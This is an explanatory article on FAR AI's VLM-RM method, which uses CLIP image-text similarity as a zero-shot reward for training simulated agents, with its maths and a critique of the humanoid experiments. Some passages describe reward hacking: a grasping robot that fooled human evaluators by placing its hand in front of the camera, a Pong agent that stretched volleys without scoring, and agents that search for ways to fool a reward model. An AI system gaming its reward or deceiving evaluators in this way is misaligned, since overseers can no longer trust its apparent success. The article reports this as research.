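# Vision-language models as zero-shot reward models: FAR AI's method for specifying rewards in plain language

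## How agents were given rewards before October 2023

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, receives a number after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. Someone has to supply the rule that produces those numbers, called the reward function, and for many tasks this is the hard part. In 2023, researchers from the AI safety organisation FAR AI, Anthropic, ETH Zurich and elsewhere proposed getting the numbers from CLIP, an existing model that matches images with text (Rocamonde, Montesinos et al., *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*). The user writes one sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and the reward is higher the better an image of the agent fits the sentence. A reward model is a trained model that supplies the reward in place of a hand-written rule.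 The researchers call their version a VLM-RM because it uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in both images and text. "Zero-shot" means that the model gets no further training for the task.

### A humanoid that should kneel

Their main test case was a human-shaped robot in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Suppose it should learn to kneel. At each moment the simulator holds a state: the positions and velocities of the robot's body parts. The agent chooses an action, here how hard to drive each joint, and the simulator computes the next state. It can also draw the scene, so every state has a rendered image. The reward function R gives each step a number. The policy is the agent's learned rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts it to maximise the total reward of an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

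R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Here s and a are the states and actions, and γ is usually just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. If R rewards only kneeling, a humanoid that kneels early and stays kneeling therefore collects more reward than one that kneels late or falls over afterwards.

That condition is difficult to meet by hand. The simulator comes with a reward for standing up, based on the height of the robot's centre of mass, but kneeling has no equally convenient measure. If the reward is for a lower centre of mass, the robot can collapse instead of kneeling. If the programmer adds a bonus for knees on the floor, the robot may settle on all fours. If the programmer also adds a bonus for an upright torso, the three bonuses have to be weighed against each other, because a robot that just stands there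 already gets the third in full. A reward of 1 for kneeling and 0 for everything else avoids the weighing, but the code must still recognise kneeling from a list of joint positions, and an untrained humanoid moving at random would almost never get a 1 to learn from.

Experts have the same trouble. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes code for a hand-written reward meant to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. The reward multiplies backward rotation by a sum of terms for height, joint power and backward movement, with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. The code took two hours to write, and the robot did flip, though less elegantly than one that learned from human feedback. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% called their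 own rewards sub-optimal.

A flawed reward can slow learning or, worse, teach the agent behaviour its designer never intended, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores highly on its reward but fails at the intended task.

### Asking people to compare

Kneeling is hard to define in code but easy to recognise, and that suggests learning the reward from human judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a system in which three things happen at once. The agent practises, using the current estimate of the reward. Software picks pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person says which clip is better. A training routine then fits a neural network, the reward model, to all the answers so far. It assumes that

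P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips. If clip 1 comes out one point ahead, the model predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time. Where the answers differ from the predictions, training shifts the rewards.

Teaching the backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy trained on roughly 70 hours of simulated experience. On eight standard simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought agents close to what they achieved with the true reward. Atari games were harder, and with 5,500 comparisons agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some but fell well short on others.

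Learned rewards can also have flaws that agents exploit. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, before the agent had shown most of the behaviour it would later discover. The resulting reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. Asking for comparisons throughout training helps because people can then judge odd behaviour as it appears.

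Human evaluators can approve the wrong behaviour if it looks right. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but only appeared to, by placing its hand between the object and the camera, and the evaluators approved. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. The evaluators were fooled because they judged a three-dimensional scene from a flat picture, and a vision-language model that scores rendered images works from the same kind of picture.

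*VLM-RM*, FAR AI's plain-language summary of the method (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023), gives the expense of human feedback as a main reason to look for an alternative. Christiano and colleagues (2017) estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. That looks modest, but the expense recurs with every new task, and someone has to keep answering questions while the agent trains, whereas writing a sentence to describe the task takes a few seconds.

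### How CLIP connects pictures with sentences

CLIP came out of research on image recognition. Earlier systems learned to sort pictures into a fixed list of categories, and every new category needed new labelled examples. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used the text that already accompanies pictures on the internet, gathering 400 million image-text pairs for *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*.

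CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Training uses batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. Combining every image in a batch with every text gives about a billion possible pairings, of which only 32,768 are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the others. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings, treated as arrows in space, point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. Radford and colleagues first tried training a model to predict the words of each caption, but found that matching whole captions to images was a far more efficient way to learn.

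After training, the text encoder can process sentences that weren't among its training captions, and the image encoder can process new pictures. Both produce embeddings in the same space, so a single calculation can score how well a sentence fits a picture. Using these scores, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

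CLIP can score how well a rendered image of a humanoid matches a sentence about kneeling, which makes it an appealing source of rewards. But CLIP is trained only to score the right caption above the wrong ones. This training doesn't require the score to rise steadily as a robot moves from standing to kneeling, and a learning agent depends on that kind of gradual signal. Experiments were needed to find out whether the score would work as a reward.

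### Attempts with vision-language models

The first results were discouraging for text. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, worked with a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, where the tasks included opening a microwave and turning a burner knob. They had recordings of good and bad attempts. For each task they ranked the recorded frames by similarity to the goal, and checked what share of the top 25 showed the task completed. They compared changes instead of single pictures, setting the difference between the goal and a starting point against the difference between the current frame and the first one. With CLIP as the model, the outcome depended heavily on how the user had specified the goal:

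| Form of the goal | Share of top 25 frames that showed it |
|---|---|
| Image of the same kitchen | 90.8% |
| Image from the internet | 60.7% |
| Drawing | 41.9% |
| Text | 9.8% |
| Random choice of frames | 11.4% |

Text did slightly worse than chance, and most of its score came from a single door-opening task. Cui and colleagues also used the similarity as a reward for an agent that learned from recordings without making new attempts. The agent reached about 91% of expert performance, compared with 81% for plain imitation of the same recordings. The goals in that experiment were internet images, so the result is little evidence of how well sentences would work.

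Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, trained policies using rewards specified in text. Their simplest version used the product of CLIP's image and text embeddings as the reward, with no further training. With this reward, a simulated double pendulum learned to balance upright about as well as it did with the task's own reward. The method failed at pushing one object close to another, stacking blocks and placing one block to the right of another. They attributed these failures to CLIP's inability to tell how objects are positioned relative to each other.

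To fix this, they used CLIP to locate each named object in randomly collected images, then applied hand-set rules to the coordinates to caption the images automatically. For example, the red block is "on the left" if its horizontal position is smaller. A CLIP-style model trained on those captions gave a reward that worked about as well as one with direct access to the objects' true positions, on all three tasks. Nobody had to label images by hand, but someone still had to know the objects' names in advance, set up suitable camera views, write the spatial rules and retrain the model.

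Minecraft, a video game whose world consists of blocks, posed a different problem because its cows look little like real ones. In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) adapted CLIP to the game using 640,000 snippets of YouTube video and their transcripts. The resulting model, MineCLIP, scores how well the agent's last 16 frames match a sentence. Across eight tasks with a checkable outcome, such as milking a cow or fighting a spider, agents trained with MineCLIP did about as well overall as agents with hand-written rewards, though results on individual tasks varied widely. On these tasks, the MineCLIP agents also received a bonus from the game when they succeeded, so their rewards did not come from language alone. Agents trained with only the bonus achieved almost nothing on six of the eight tasks, which suggests that MineCLIP contributed a good deal.

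Unmodified CLIP scored 0% on all eight tasks, a worrying result for anyone hoping to skip the extra training. The tasks included the spider fight, which agents won 48% of the time with only the success bonus as a reward. Fan and colleagues suspect that the game's creatures look so unlike real animals that CLIP's signal was actively misleading.

A year later, in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) used a different kind of model, DeepMind's Flamingo, which answers questions about images and video in words. They showed it clips and asked, for example, whether the agent had successfully placed the cactus left of the sofa. In a simulated household, its answers were close to chance until they trained it further on human verdicts, using more than half a million recorded episodes. It then judged 83% of new episodes correctly for familiar tasks, but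 only 59% for unfamiliar ones, where guessing would give 50%.

Du and colleagues then used such a detector to pick out successful demonstrations by human operators of a robot arm, and trained policies to imitate those demonstrations. The policies succeeded in 55% to 75% of trials, depending on the task. This is an easier test for the detector than reinforcement learning, because an agent that earns reward from the detector will, in effect, search for ways to fool it, which people demonstrating how to insert a gear don't do. The experiment did not show how reliable such a detector would be when used to reward an agent.

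### Language models that write the reward

Another approach was to have a language model write the reward code instead of a person. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, a one-sentence goal and a Python description of the environment, and had it write the reward as code. On 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks, policies trained on this code did as well as or better than policies trained on expert-written rewards. A person could also watch a video of the outcome and type a correction, and GPT-4 would revise the code.

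Eureka, released in October 2023, the same month as VLM-RM, automated the revision of reward functions. GPT-4 receives the environment's source code and writes 16 candidate reward functions. The system trains and evaluates a policy on each one, then returns the best candidate and its training statistics to GPT-4 for another round. Ma and colleagues report that the final reward functions outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

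These results are better than any CLIP had produced, but they depend on information that may not be available for a kneeling task. The code reads quantities such as the position of a fingertip directly from the simulator. With only a camera, the system has to estimate these quantities first. Xie and colleagues did this for a real robot arm, using a depth camera and an image-segmentation model. Eureka also needs a score for how well each policy did the task. Nobody had written such a score for kneeling, and writing one is much of the original problem of specifying a reward.

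Rocamonde and colleagues set out to address the remaining case: a task that a person can recognise in an image, with no reward code to start from, no fine-tuning of the model and no human labels in training. In their review of earlier work, they credit Mahmoudieh and colleagues with the first success at rewards from text, and note that robotic manipulation required fine-tuning. They do not mention the pendulum experiment, in which the similarity score had already worked without fine-tuning on a very simple body. Nobody had yet shown that the score could be used to train a humanoid with many joints to hold a pose, or whether a larger CLIP model would make this possible.

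## October 2023: turning a sentence into a reward

Five researchers developed VLM-RM: Juan Rocamonde at FAR AI, Victoriano Montesinos at Vertebra, Elvis Nava at the ETH AI Center, Ethan Perez at Anthropic and David Lindner at ETH Zurich. Perez proposed the project and Lindner led it. Rocamonde built the experimental infrastructure and ran most of the experiments, and Montesinos wrote the parallel rendering and training code that let the team use larger CLIP models. The team gave a talk at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on decision making and then published the paper at ICLR 2024.

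### The similarity score as a reward

In general, the reward model can be any VLM that takes a task description and an image and returns a number. It could also take extra context, such as a conversation in which the user explains what the task means. For their experiments, Rocamonde and colleagues used a much simpler version, in which the model is CLIP and the task description is a single sentence called the goal prompt.

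CLIP embeds the goal prompt and a rendered image of the current state, and the program rescales both embeddings to length 1. Call the results g, for the goal, and s, for the image. (Earlier, s stood for the simulator's state. From here on it is the embedding of a picture of that state.) The reward is the cosine similarity of the two, which for vectors of length 1 is simply their dot product:

reward = s · g

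It equals the first number in s times the first number in g, plus the second times the second, and so on.

This reward depends on a single still image. Two frames that look identical get the same reward even if the robot is at rest in one and falling in the other. The method therefore suits tasks with a recognisable end state, such as kneeling, better than tasks defined by movement, such as walking with a limp. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest replacing the image encoder with a video encoder to extend the method to tasks defined by movement.

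The scores also fall in a narrow band. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), which used CLIP to grade image captions, reported no negative values and a general range of about 0 to 0.4. A good frame and a bad one may therefore differ by only a few hundredths. This is a problem because irrelevant features of the picture, such as the background or how much of the robot is in view, may shift the score by just as much. The small scale alone does no harm, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged.

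### The training loop

Reinforcement learning algorithms don't depend on where their rewards come from, so Rocamonde and colleagues took standard ones from an open-source library, stable-baselines3, and replaced the environment's reward with CLIP's. The program embeds the goal prompt once, at the start. Then it repeats these steps:

1. The current policy chooses an action, the simulator computes the next state, and the renderer draws it.
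2. The program stores the step, still without a reward, in a buffer.
3. Once the buffer holds a full batch, CLIP's image encoder processes all the images together, and the program computes a reward for each.
4. The steps, now with rewards, move to a second store called the replay buffer.
5. The learning algorithm draws past steps from the replay buffer and uses them to update the policy.

The choice of algorithm depends on the actions available. Deep Q-Network (DQN) estimates the total future reward from each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. That works when there are only a few options, such as pushing left or right. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) handles actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to drive a joint. It trains one network to choose actions and others to estimate the future reward, with a bonus for keeping the choices somewhat random so that the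 agent keeps exploring.

Both algorithms learn from stored experience, so a reward can arrive some time after the action. CLIP does not change during training, so a reward computed early in the run is still valid at the end. A reward model learned from human comparisons, by contrast, changes as people provide more comparisons.

Scoring in batches matters because CLIP has to process so many frames. The first tests ran for three million steps each. Hessel and colleagues processed about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute with a small CLIP model on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, scoring three million frames would take more than 12 hours. Rocamonde and colleagues spread the rendering and the CLIP scoring over four professional graphics cards, and ran the policy updates on one.

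### Goal-baseline regularization

The plain score rewards everything about a picture that fits the sentence. "A humanoid robot kneeling" includes "a humanoid robot", so a frame can score higher by showing the robot more clearly, whatever the robot is doing. Rocamonde and colleagues propose an optional correction. The user writes a second sentence, the baseline prompt, which describes the scene without the goal. For all the humanoid tasks, it is "a humanoid robot". The correction gives more weight to the difference between the two sentences.

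Let b be the embedding of the baseline prompt, also rescaled to length 1. Moving from b towards g along the straight line through them means moving from "a humanoid robot" towards "a humanoid robot kneeling". The image embedding s lies off this line, and its projection p is the point on the line closest to it. The step from p to s is at right angles to the line and contains everything about the image that is unrelated to the difference between the two prompts.

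The regularization strength α, a number from 0 to 1, sets how far to move the image embedding towards the line:

v = αp + (1 − α)s

The reward depends on how close the moved point v is to the goal:

reward = 1 − ½‖v − g‖²

The bars stand for length, so ‖v − g‖ is the distance from v to g. To see what α does, split the path from g to v into a part along the line and a part at right angles to it:

v − g = (p − g) + (1 − α)(s − p)

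By Pythagoras' theorem the squared lengths add up, which gives

reward = 1 − ½‖p − g‖² − ½(1 − α)²‖s − p‖²

The first penalty measures how far the picture falls short of the goal along the line, and the second measures how far the picture is from the line. The parameter α reduces only the second penalty.

At α = 0 both penalties count in full. Together they equal half the squared distance from s to g, which for vectors of length 1 is 1 − s·g. The reward is then s·g, the plain cosine similarity. At α = 1 the second penalty disappears, and writing out the first gives

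reward = 1 − (1 − g·b − (s·g − s·b))² / (4 − 4g·b)

The term g·b depends only on the two prompts, so it stays fixed throughout training. The picture affects the reward only through s·g − s·b, which is how much better it fits the goal prompt than the baseline prompt. The reward rises with this difference until it reaches 1 − g·b, where p equals g. If the difference increases further, p moves past g and the reward falls.

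For α between 0 and 1, the formula is a weighted average of the plain similarity, with weight (1 − α)², and the fully projected reward, which gets the rest. Because of the square, the weight on the plain similarity falls quickly as α rises, to 64% at α = 0.2, 25% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.9.

This can change which frame gets the higher reward. Suppose the two prompts have a similarity of g·b = 0.80. In one frame the robot is kneeling but partly hidden. In the other it stands in full view, so the image matches "a humanoid robot" very well and also scores high on the goal prompt.

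| | Kneeling frame | Standing frame |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to goal prompt, s·g | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Similarity to baseline prompt, s·b | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Difference, s·g − s·b | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Reward at α = 0 | 0.300 | 0.320 |
| Reward at α = 0.5 | 0.795 | 0.789 |
| Reward at α = 1 | 0.960 | 0.945 |

Plain similarity wrongly ranks the standing frame higher. At α = 1, the kneeling frame gets 1 − (0.20 − 0.02)²/0.8, or about 0.960, and the standing frame gets 1 − (0.20 + 0.01)²/0.8, or about 0.945. At α = 0.5, the kneeling frame's reward is a quarter of 0.300 plus three quarters of 0.960, and it is still narrowly ahead. With these numbers, the kneeling frame overtakes the standing frame at an α of about 0.35.

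The rewards in the lower rows are much higher because α is larger, not because the pictures fit the text better. Most of the distance between an image embedding and a text embedding lies off the line, and a larger α removes more of that distance for every frame. The agent learns from the difference between frames at the same α.

Although full projection gets the example right, Rocamonde and colleagues point out that the direction from baseline to goal may not capture everything relevant. That direction comes from just two sentences. Suppose that in CLIP's space the step from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" mostly reflected being low to the ground. Full projection would then reward crawling as much as kneeling, because it would discard the part of the image embedding that could tell them apart. An intermediate α keeps some of that information.

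Rocamonde and colleagues found the method fairly insensitive to the exact value of α, with most intermediate values working better than 0 or 1. Someone still has to choose a value, though, and checking that choice requires a true reward or human labels, which a new task doesn't come with. Later users have not settled on a standard value. *RMTL* (2026), a system that trains robots on long manipulation tasks by splitting the tasks into small steps, adapts the same projection with α = 0.9. Rocamonde and colleagues left regularization off for their main humanoid experiments.

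### First tests: a pole and a car

Before trying the humanoid, the researchers tested the method on two standard tasks, CartPole and MountainCar. Each has a known correct reward, which they could compare with CLIP's scores. They used the first prompts they tried.

In CartPole, a pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The goal prompt was "pole vertically upright on top of the cart" and the baseline prompt was "pole and cart". The agent learned with DQN.

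In MountainCar, a car starts in a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to its right. The goal prompt was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag", and the baseline prompt was "a car in the mountain". The agent learned with SAC because it can vary how hard the car accelerates. The engine is too weak to drive the car straight up the hill. According to the equations in Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous* documentation, full throttle adds at most 0.0015 to the car's speed at each step, while the steepest part of the slope takes away 0.0025. The car has to roll back up the left side first to gain momentum, so an agent trained only to get closer to the flag at each step will get stuck. Rocamonde and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.9999, so that a reward 1,000 steps away still counts about 90% as much as an immediate one.

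Both exercises needed a change before they could serve as a fair test. In the standard version described in Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* documentation, the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step, and the episode ends as soon as the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves the track. If a reward model gave 0.25 to every picture, an agent that dropped the pole after 10 steps would collect 2.5 in total, while one that balanced it for 200 steps would collect 50. The agent would learn to balance the pole because longer episodes earn more, even though the reward contains no information about the pole.

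MountainCar has the opposite problem. Its episodes end when the car reaches the flag, so any constant penalty teaches the agent to get there quickly to stop the losses. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and human feedback, a reward model can solve both tasks in their usual form just by giving rewards with the correct sign. CLIP's scores are positive in practice, so early endings would have improved its results on CartPole but hurt them on MountainCar, where reaching the flag would have cut off all further reward.

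Rocamonde and colleagues therefore removed the early endings. CartPole episodes always lasted 200 steps. In MountainCar, a car that reached the goal stayed there, so nothing the policy did afterwards could affect its total reward. According to their appendix, the agent instead receives a negative reward for dropping the pole and a positive one for reaching the flag. CLIP replaces the environment's reward during training, so these rewards are presumably part of the true reward used to check the results. If the agents also received them while learning, the tests would be much weaker evidence for CLIP as a reward model.

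The researchers first plotted CLIP's reward against the pole's angle and the car's position. For CartPole, the reward was highest when the pole was upright, whatever the regularization strength α, and regularization made little difference. The agents learned the task, and Lindner and colleagues note that the method worked without regularization or tuning.

For MountainCar, the reward peaked roughly where it should, near the flag, but it was poorly shaped along the way. An agent starting in the valley doesn't receive the highest reward until it has climbed the hill, so the rewards before that point have to guide it there. With the standard graphics, no agent learned the task.

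The researchers then added realistic textures to the mountain and the car. Combined with regularization, this made the reward much smoother, and at larger values of α its curve resembled the hill. That shape could be especially helpful because, if the reward also rises on the left slope, the agent is rewarded for the backward swing it needs to gain speed. With the textures, agents succeeded 100% of the time at most values of α. Regularization clearly improved the shape of the reward, but its effect on the success rate is harder to judge because most settings reached 100%.

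Rocamonde and colleagues conclude that CLIP gives useful rewards only when the images are realistic enough, since CLIP learned mostly from images unlike the flat shapes of a simple simulator. The failure of unmodified CLIP in Minecraft fits this explanation. CartPole fits it less well, because its standard graphics are also a few flat shapes, yet CLIP's reward worked without changes. A vertical pole may be easier to recognise than a car on a hilltop. The new textures were also meant to make the scene look more like "a car at the peak of a mountain", so they may have helped by matching the prompt better as well as by adding realism. In either case, a user who hopes to specify a task with one sentence may also have to change the simulator's graphics.

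## October 2023: the humanoid experiments and the effect of model size

CartPole and MountainCar come with their own rewards, so experiments on them could only show that the method works where it isn't needed. Rocamonde and colleagues ran the real test on a humanoid, which they tried to teach eight poses, each from a single sentence. Only one of the poses, standing up, already had a reward function.

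### Eight poses

The researchers used Humanoid-v4, a standard version of the robot in MuJoCo, but recoloured the robot and the background to look more realistic. They also replaced the default camera with a fixed one angled slightly downwards, because the default camera moves with the robot and can make some poses impossible to judge. The reward was the plain cosine similarity (α = 0) from ViT-bigG-14, the largest of the four CLIP models in the study.

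The researchers trained each policy with SAC for 10 million steps, split into 100,000 episodes of 100 steps, each an attempt at a pose. The discount factor γ was 0.95, so a reward 14 steps ahead counted about half as much as an immediate one. The researchers tuned the training settings in preliminary runs on kneeling and used the same settings for all eight tasks. According to their appendix, the prompts were the first ones they tried.

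For each task, the researchers trained policies with four random seeds, saving a copy every 128,000 steps. They picked the copy with the highest CLIP reward across all four runs. Montesinos, who did the human evaluations, then watched 100 episodes of that policy and sorted them by how long the robot held the pose (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 steps). An episode counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it.

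| Goal prompt | What the rater looked for | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "a humanoid robot kneeling" | Both knees on the floor, without losing balance | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | Seated, knees on the floor and facing out, feet facing in | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up" | Standing without falling | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up, with both arms raised" | Standing with both arms up | 100% |
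| "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | On the floor with legs stretched out to the sides | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" | Both hands at the base of the hips, not on the chest | 64% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up on one leg" | Only one leg touching the floor, without losing balance | 0% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" | Arms actually crossed, not just hands touching | 0% |

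Five perfect scores are a strong result for untuned prompts and training without human labels. Picking the policy by its CLIP reward is also fair, because someone with a new task and no labels could do the same. But all 100 episodes for a task come from one policy, the best of four runs by that measure, so the perfect score for kneeling shows that this policy kneels reliably but doesn't measure how often training produces one that does.

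A single author, who had an interest in the outcome, did all the rating. Rocamonde and colleagues warn on their project page that the numbers might be misleading, and they posted videos so that readers can judge for themselves. The scores of 0% and 100% are fairly reliable, because even a biased rater would have trouble scoring a robot that never kneels as one that always does. The 64% for hands on hips depends more on where the rater drew the line between hip and chest.

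The researchers think the robot may have failed to stand on one leg because its round feet make the pose very hard or even impossible in this simulator. Hands on hips and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and they suspect that CLIP can't detect such small differences in posture. Further work on the prompts and training settings brought no major improvement. Lindner and colleagues add that the robot could briefly stand on one leg or cross its arms, but not competently.

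If CLIP can't recognise crossed arms, the reward is wrong and a better model should help, but if round feet are the problem, the reward may be fine and a better model would change nothing. Scoring some labelled pictures of each pose would help to distinguish these explanations, but the researchers report such scores only for kneeling. In the abstract, they attribute all the failures to known limits of vision-language models, which doesn't fit what they say about the feet.

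### Changing the graphics and the camera

To find out how much the recolouring and the new camera had contributed, Rocamonde and colleagues repeated the kneeling task without them:

| Graphics | Camera | Success rate on kneeling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| New | Original | 91% |
| New | New | 100% |

The new graphics accounted for most of the improvement, as they had in MountainCar. The researchers did not test the new camera with the old graphics, so the camera might have helped more if they had changed it first.

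The method again took some human work beyond writing a single sentence, this time on the camera as well as the graphics. That is still much less work than writing a reward function for the lotus position, and the same changes applied to all eight poses.

### Scoring a reward model without training an agent

Testing a reward model this way takes 10 million simulated steps, and then a person has to watch the results. To compare many versions more quickly, the researchers used EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) for comparing two reward functions directly. It ranges from 0 to 1, and lower means closer agreement. It ignores differences that can't affect which policy is best. For example, the distance is 0 if one reward function is double the other.

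For a pose, the second reward function can be a person's verdict on each picture: 1 if the robot is kneeling and 0 if it isn't. Both rewards then depend only on the state the robot has reached, and the general formula reduces to

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between CLIP's reward and the human label over a set of pictures. Perfect correlation gives a distance of 0. A reward unrelated to kneeling has ρ = 0 and a distance of about 0.71, and one that is exactly backwards has a distance of 1.

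Because the label is only ever 0 or 1, the correlation has a simple form:

ρ = √(p(1 − p)) × (average reward when kneeling − average reward otherwise) / σ

Here p is the share of pictures that show kneeling and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, a measure of how widely they spread. Suppose half the pictures show kneeling, their average reward is 0.30, the average for the rest is 0.28, and σ is 0.02. Then ρ = 0.5 × 0.02 / 0.02 = 0.5, and the distance is √0.25, or 0.5. For a given p, ρ and the distance depend on the gap between the two averages relative to σ.

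For the pictures, the researchers collected frames from every policy saved during the kneeling run in which the largest model had given the highest reward. One researcher labelled each frame as kneeling or not.

### Four sizes of CLIP

Rocamonde and colleagues used this measure to compare four CLIP models on the kneeling task. RN50 is one of OpenAI's original models. The other three come from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trained its own versions of CLIP on LAION-5B, a public collection of images and captions. Researchers usually measure a model's size by counting its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

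| Model | Parameters (approximate) | Success rate on kneeling |
|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 0.1 billion | 0% |
| ViT-L-14 | 0.4 billion | 0% |
| ViT-H-14 | 1 billion | 0% |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 2.5 billion | 100% |

The success rates, which cover two seeds per model, jump from 0% to 100% between the last two rows. The EPIC distance instead fell steadily from roughly 0.6 for the smallest model to roughly 0.4 for the largest, dropping by about the same amount with each doubling in model size. This corresponds to a rise in correlation from about 0.3 to about 0.7.

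The researchers conclude that reward quality improves predictably with model size, but that it is hard to predict how large the model must be for an agent to learn the task. They note that other large models also improve smoothly overall but make sudden gains on particular tasks.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The correlation is an average over many pictures, while the agent looks for whatever pose pays best. Suppose a small model gives kneeling 0.30 and a half-crouch 0.31. The agent learns to crouch and never kneels. If a slightly better model gives the crouch 0.29, the correlation barely changes, but kneeling is now the best-paid pose and the success rate can go from 0% to 100%. This would also explain how a correlation of only about 0.7 was good enough for perfect kneeling. (Whether the smaller models failed in this way is unclear. Their rewards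 may instead have been too noisy for the agent to learn anything from them.)

It also means that a reward can have a low EPIC distance and still be bad. The researchers' appendix goes too far in stating that, for tasks with a yes-or-no goal, the quality of the best policy depends entirely on the correlation. Gleave and colleagues had already built a counterexample. In a simple maze, they took the correct reward and changed it around one out-of-the-way spot so that the spot gave more reward than the real goal. This reward was only 0.017 away from the correct one when measured on the places that a randomly moving agent visits. Agents trained on it scored about −30 on average, compared with −5 for agents trained on the correct reward. When the test data also included an expert's route around the wall, the distance rose to 0.397, which revealed the problem.

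Later theoretical results are consistent with this. *STARC* (2023), which proposes other ways to measure differences between reward functions, proves that a small EPIC distance does not limit the share of achievable reward an agent may lose. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can be accurate on its test data and still produce a poor policy, mainly because training leads the agent into situations that the data did not cover.

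That is a concern for the kneeling pictures, since they all come from a run with the largest model. They include early, clumsy attempts as well as successful kneeling, so they cover more than an expert's behaviour. But they may leave out odd poses that the smaller models rewarded, because those would have appeared in the smaller models' own runs. They probably also make the largest model look better than it is. The robot was trained on that model's reward, so later frames tend to score higher with it, and those frames also come from after the robot had learned to kneel. Some of the correlation therefore comes from how the researchers chose the pictures. Frames from all four models' runs would have made a fairer test.

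### Was it the size?

In these runs, the humanoid's success rate at kneeling was 0% with ViT-H-14 as the reward model and 100% with ViT-bigG-14. Even with only two seeds, that difference is too large to be explained by a generous rater. There is less evidence for the broader claim that larger models make better reward models.

The evidence on the effect of model size comes from a single pose, kneeling. Lindner and colleagues say they didn't test the effect on other tasks because human evaluation is expensive, though they would expect similar results. The team had also tuned its training settings on kneeling. If they used the largest model for this, the settings may have suited its rewards better than those of the smaller models.

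The four models also differ in more than size. RN50 has a different type of image encoder from the other three and was trained on different data, so the comparison of size alone rests on three models. The benchmarks collected in *EVA-CLIP-18B* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) show how much the training data can matter. A CLIP model of the same design as ViT-H-14, trained on more carefully filtered images, averaged 78.3% on 27 image classification tests, while ViT-bigG-14, with two and a half times as many parameters, averaged 76.2%. The 2023 study did not test a model trained on such filtered images on kneeling. Success there would have pointed to the quality of a model's training rather than its size.

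Rocamonde and colleagues call ViT-bigG-14 the largest publicly available CLIP model, but a bigger one already existed. *EVA-CLIP*, published in March 2023, includes test results for EVA-02-CLIP-E/14+. Sun and colleagues put that model at 5 billion parameters, twice the size of ViT-bigG-14, and their own model from February 2024 has 18 billion. Testing EVA-02-CLIP-E/14+ would have been a useful check on the trend, particularly on the two arm poses where the researchers blamed CLIP's visual perception.

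### Regularization on the humanoid

Goal-baseline regularization, the optional correction that uses the second prompt, brought the kneeling reward closer to the human labels at every model size, and it helped the small models most. It could not raise the largest model's success rate, which was already 100% without it, and Rocamonde and colleagues say they might need a finer measure to see any benefit to the kneeling itself.

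The three weaker tasks (crossed arms, hands on hips and standing on one leg) left room for improvement, so the researchers retrained those agents with the regularization strength α set to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The results were about the same as without regularization at 0.2 and worse at higher values. The researchers suggest that regularization may be more useful for small models, or that it may improve the reward too little to affect the agent's behaviour. They didn't investigate further because of the cost of human evaluation.

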